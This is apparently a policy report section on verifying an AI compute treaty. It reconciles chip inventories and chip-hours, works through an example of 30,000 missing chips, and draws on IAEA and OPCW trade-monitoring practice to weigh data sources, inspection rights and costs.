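**missing chips = baseline + chips made or imported since − chips exported or destroyed − chips found**

Factory and trade records supply most of these figures, but inspectors have to verify the baseline and count the chips they find.

The other comparison is between the time available on the chips that inspectors found and the time that their operators can account for:

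**unexplained chip-hours = chips found × hours in the period − chip-hours explained**

An operator can account for a chip-hour by showing what the chip computed or that it was idle. Trade records end at delivery, so this evidence has to come from the site. Baker and colleagues call this check "compute accounting" and would look for declared work that seems to take too long and chips that use more power than the declared work needs.

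Monitors should match chips by serial number, because errors in the totals can cancel out. If a supplier forgets to report 1,000 chips and the buyer moves 1,000 others to a secret site, the totals will agree. Finding more chips than the records show would also be a warning. If inspectors found 240,000 chips in a country whose records showed 230,000, some chips must have arrived without a record, and there might be other unrecorded chips that the inspectors hadn't found.

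### A worked example

Suppose records show that a country has received 230,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100. Operators declare 200,000 of them, and inspectors confirm that number. At 40% of its peak, each chip could perform about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days:

10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^21 FLOP

The missing 30,000 chips could therefore perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

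The 200,000 declared chips had 144 million chip-hours available over the same 30 days. If the operators can explain 95% of them, the other 5% is 7.2 million chip-hours, which is as much as 10,000 chips provide in a month and enough for another 10^25 FLOP.

Together, the missing chips and the unexplained hours could have provided about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors who visited only the declared sites would have overlooked three quarters of this. A monitor with only trade records would know that 230,000 chips had arrived, but not that any were missing.

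These figures are upper limits, and the true amount of hidden computing could be zero. If the 230,000 chips arrived at a steady rate over two years and operators took three months to install each delivery, about 29,000 would be waiting in storage at any time. That would explain nearly all the missing chips, and inspectors could confirm it by opening the crates.

### What each gap should trigger

The monitor should search for missing chips. It could list their serial numbers, ask each seller and buyer for the last recorded location, and then run location checks to see which chips still respond. If all 30,000 were running in one place, they would draw about 42 megawatts, enough to show up in electricity records and satellite images. If the country cannot account for the chips by a fixed deadline, suppliers should pause new shipments and inspectors should be able to visit suspected sites.

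The right deadline for an inquiry depends on the compute threshold. The missing chips would need about 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so an inquiry that took a month could still interrupt the run. They could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day. At that threshold, the inquiry might find a violation afterwards but would almost certainly be too slow to prevent one.

When chip-hours are unexplained, inspectors already know which building the chips are in and should question its operator. The pattern of the missing time matters as much as the amount. If every chip has 72 unexplained minutes a day, scattered at random, the likely causes are faults and restarts. If the use of 10,000 connected chips is unexplained for the whole month, inspectors should suspect a training run.

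Inspectors could start with the largest blocks of unexplained time. Ten thousand working H100s need about 14 megawatts, and idle ones need far less, so inspectors could use a power meter to test a claim that the chips were idle. If the operator said the chips had been working, inspectors could ask for the logs and repeat a sample of the computation. The draft treaty would require the operator to switch off any chips whose use remained unexplained.

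### How the IAEA uses trade data

The IAEA already compares records in this way. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes the rules for states that have accepted the protocol, which gives the agency more information and access than a standard safeguards agreement. Every three months, these states report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, including the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it. An importing state under the protocol must confirm a delivery if the IAEA asks.

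Analysts compare the reports with each other and with public trade data. If several reliable sources point to an export that a state did not report, the IAEA can write to ask for clarification. It can also request "complementary access", a visit beyond its routine inspections. Goodman and Stern add that trade records have sometimes helped the agency work out when an activity started or stopped, and that some of these timelines contradicted other information it had received.

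Checks of trade declarations often begin with ordinary statistics. *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, by Mead, follows an analyst who compares declarations with sources such as Comtrade, the UN's public trade database, looking for differences in quantities, dates, names and addresses. The IAEA monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts regularly, but looks at goods with many other uses, such as lasers and carbon fibre, case by case.

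The IAEA also learns of some purchases that may never take place, because several governments voluntarily pass on enquiries that suppliers in their countries have received (Marinova, 2014, *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*). A monitor of AI chips would benefit from the same kind of information. If a seller turned away an unknown company that wanted 20,000 chips, the attempt would not appear in any customs record, but the company might try another seller.

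Governments have been reluctant to make such sharing more formal. An IAEA committee considered a proposal to give the agency information about procurement enquiries and refused export applications, but could not agree on specific recommendations, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Unfair Trade* (2009).

Trade data also help the agency decide how closely to inspect a country. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021) explains that analysts use trade and industrial information to estimate how quickly a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. This estimate influences the type, intensity and frequency of the agency's checks. An AI monitor could similarly estimate how long a country would need to complete a forbidden training run with its missing chips, and send inspectors first to the countries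 with the shortest times.

The IAEA's list of reportable equipment is badly out of date. Goodman and Stern trace it to a suppliers' control list from April 1994. The suppliers have amended their own list 13 times since then, but nobody has formally proposed an update to the IAEA's version. Chips change much faster than reactor parts, so an AI agreement would need a technical body that could update its list without new negotiations.

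Matching records also takes a lot of work. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), the IAEA was receiving reports of about 500,000 transfers of nuclear material a year. Software could match about 95% of the transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. Staff had to work through the rest, and some could stay unresolved for years. In one practice case, a government had reported an export, but the ship broke down and returned to port without delivering the material.

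Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the receiver report the same batch name and quantity as the shipper, and send any corrections afterwards. The joint unit that handled Iraq's import notices solved a similar problem by giving each transaction its own number, and serial numbers could do the same for chips.

### Why mismatched declarations are weak evidence

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporting and importing states both declare their yearly trade in listed chemicals. OPCW (2025) reports that the two states' figures disagreed for 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers declared for 2023 that were large enough to compare. The mismatches involved 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports a similar rate for 2019, with 581 mismatches out of 817 (71%), and similar rates for earlier years.

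OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly innocent causes for mismatches between countries' trade declarations. One official may write "1,500 tonnes" to mean one and a half, and another may read it as one thousand five hundred. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the two countries' declarations for different years. An exporter may name as the destination a country that the chemical only passed through, and a government may not know what enters its free ports.

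Because so many mismatches are innocent, a new one hardly changes the probability of a violation. Suppose that one transfer in 100 is a diversion, that every diversion produces a mismatch, and that 70% of legitimate transfers do too. By Bayes' rule, a mismatch raises the probability of a diversion from 1% to only 1.4%. If better records cut that 70% to 2%, a mismatch would raise the probability to 34%.

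Trade records should be easier to match for chips than for chemicals. Chips come in whole units, so nobody can confuse litres with kilograms or disagree about the strength of a mixture. Serial numbers would let a monitor see which chips were missing, whereas chemical declarations give only a yearly total for each trading partner. But some shipments would still leave in one reporting period and arrive in the next, and transit countries and free ports would cause confusion.

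Late reports would be a more serious problem for AI. Only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past chemical activities in 2024 met the deadline. Even quarterly reports, like those the IAEA receives, could arrive after the missing chips in the example had finished a run of 10^26 FLOP. An AI agreement would need to require notice of each shipment within days.

### Which data a monitor would need

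The table lists seven sources that could fill the gaps in trade records. "Request" means that a sanctions panel could ask for the data today using its normal powers, if its mandate covered AI chips. "Entry" means that the monitor would need a new legal right to enter sites.

| Source | Question it answers | Holder | Access needed | Main weakness | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | How many chips exist? | Chip designers and factories | Output and shipping records with serial numbers | A state can understate its own factories' output | Request; entry to check factories |
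| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where? | Sellers now, a registry body later | Notices of every sale and move | False notices, and older chips that nobody registered | Request for sales records; entry for spot checks |
| Cloud customers | Who rents chips, and for how long? | Cloud companies | Bills and identity records | Front companies, and customers who use several providers | Request |
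| Electricity | Where are the large clusters, and how busy are they? | Utilities and grid operators | Bills and meter readings | Small sites blend in, and total use does not identify the work | Request |
| Site sensors | Are the chips training a model? | The monitor | Meters on site or probes at the chips | Disguised training, and other work with a similar pattern | Entry |
| Operator logs | What did each chip do? | Data centre operators | Full records, with samples to repeat | Omissions and forgery | Request for copies; entry to check them |
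| Human reports | What do the records leave out? | Staff and contractors | Safe channels and private interviews | Fear of punishment, and small secret teams | Request for volunteers; entry for interviews on site |

A panel can't compel anyone to answer, so its requests would work best with third parties, such as a foreign chip factory or a cloud company with customers in the suspected country.

Cloud records are the most promising source that doesn't require entry. Ansari rates them as usable now because companies already keep them for billing. In one proposal Ansari describes, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The companies would have to share their totals with someone to catch a customer who split its rentals among them.

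Scher and Thiergart describe a simple register in which operators record whether each job was training or inference, which model it involved and how large it was. They think an operator could probably falsify such a register unless inspectors reran some of the computation.

A tamper-proof counter inside each chip could measure its FLOP directly and make much of this reconstruction unnecessary. Ansari cites an estimate that such a counter might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement signed today therefore could not rely on these counters for at least five years.

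*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that reduce communication between chips but not the total computing a run needs. Chip counts therefore matter more as training spreads over many small sites and detection at any one site becomes less reliable.

### What a right of entry involves

The UN Security Council has assigned inspectors to check activities before. According to the *U.S. Statement* (2025) on Iran, the restored UN resolutions ban uranium enrichment and ask the IAEA to verify the ban. An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way, with a panel tracing chips and payments while an inspectorate checked data centres. The two would need to share their findings to notice the 30,000 missing chips.

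A right of entry can be very specific. A 2016 OPCW decision requires inspections twice a year at each of two sites of a Syrian research centre, with "full and unfettered access to all buildings at these sites". Inspectors detected a listed chemical at one of the sites in November 2018, and six years later they still lacked the technical information to close the matter. A mandate for AI inspections should therefore also specify what happens when inspectors find something and the operator does not explain it.

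### Cost, intrusion and assurance

Inspection visits would cost little compared with the chips, which cost around $3 billion for one cluster of 100,000 H100s. In 2014, the IAEA's safeguards department had about 850 people, who spent about 13,000 days in the field and covered some 1,300 sites, or about ten days per site (IAEA 2015). At that rate, inspecting 200 large AI clusters would take about 2,000 days a year, although a data centre might take far longer to examine than a small nuclear site.

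Most nuclear inspections also take place at sites that states have declared. The agency used complementary access only 78 times in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and design checks. An AI monitor might need its most intrusive powers only occasionally if it could tell from routine data where to use them.

Visits can improve the records as well. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024, about 4% of those subject to inspection. In 108 cases, its inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because of errors in the declarations, they also went to three sites that were not subject to inspection.

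It is much harder to gain assurance about a whole country than about its declared sites. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities in 2024. Of the 137 states where it had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. An AI monitor should expect to spend years determining whether a country has anything undeclared, especially if it starts without a baseline.

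For AI companies, the greatest drawback may be the risk to their secrets. How much inspectors would need to see depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows what share of their time the 200,000 declared chips in the example, again running at 40% of peak, would need for one complete training run.

| Size of run | Share of chip-hours over 30 days | Share of chip-hours over a year |
|---|---|---|
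| 10^26 FLOP | 48% | 4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.48% | 0.04% |

If 5% of chip-hours stayed unexplained for one month, inspectors could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on the declared chips in that month, but not one of 10^25. If the share stayed at 5% all year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would fit within the unexplained chip-hours. For inspectors to rule out a run at the draft treaty's limit over a year, operators would have to explain more than 99.96% of their chip-hours, and ordinary faults could easily exceed the remaining 0.04%.

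Reconciliation therefore suits a ban on the largest runs much better than it suits the draft treaty's limit. To verify such a ban, inspectors could start with the least intrusive evidence. A power meter might show that 3% of the chip-hours were idle, and sensors might identify most of the rest as inference. The operator would then need to open its logs only for the remainder. Inspectors would still need to check some of the inference in detail, because it might be part of a reinforcement learning run.

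Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, even more intrusive accounting might leave too much time unexplained. Restricting the connections between chips or switching off chips that have no approved use would probably give more assurance than requiring more detailed accounts.

Delays in inspection would also reduce assurance. IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared nuclear material, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurance about that material. Inspectors who arrive late at a data centre can still count the chips, but they can't recover power readings that nobody took. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring operators to start keeping sealed meter readings and logs on the day it was signed, even if inspectors were not yet ready to examine them.
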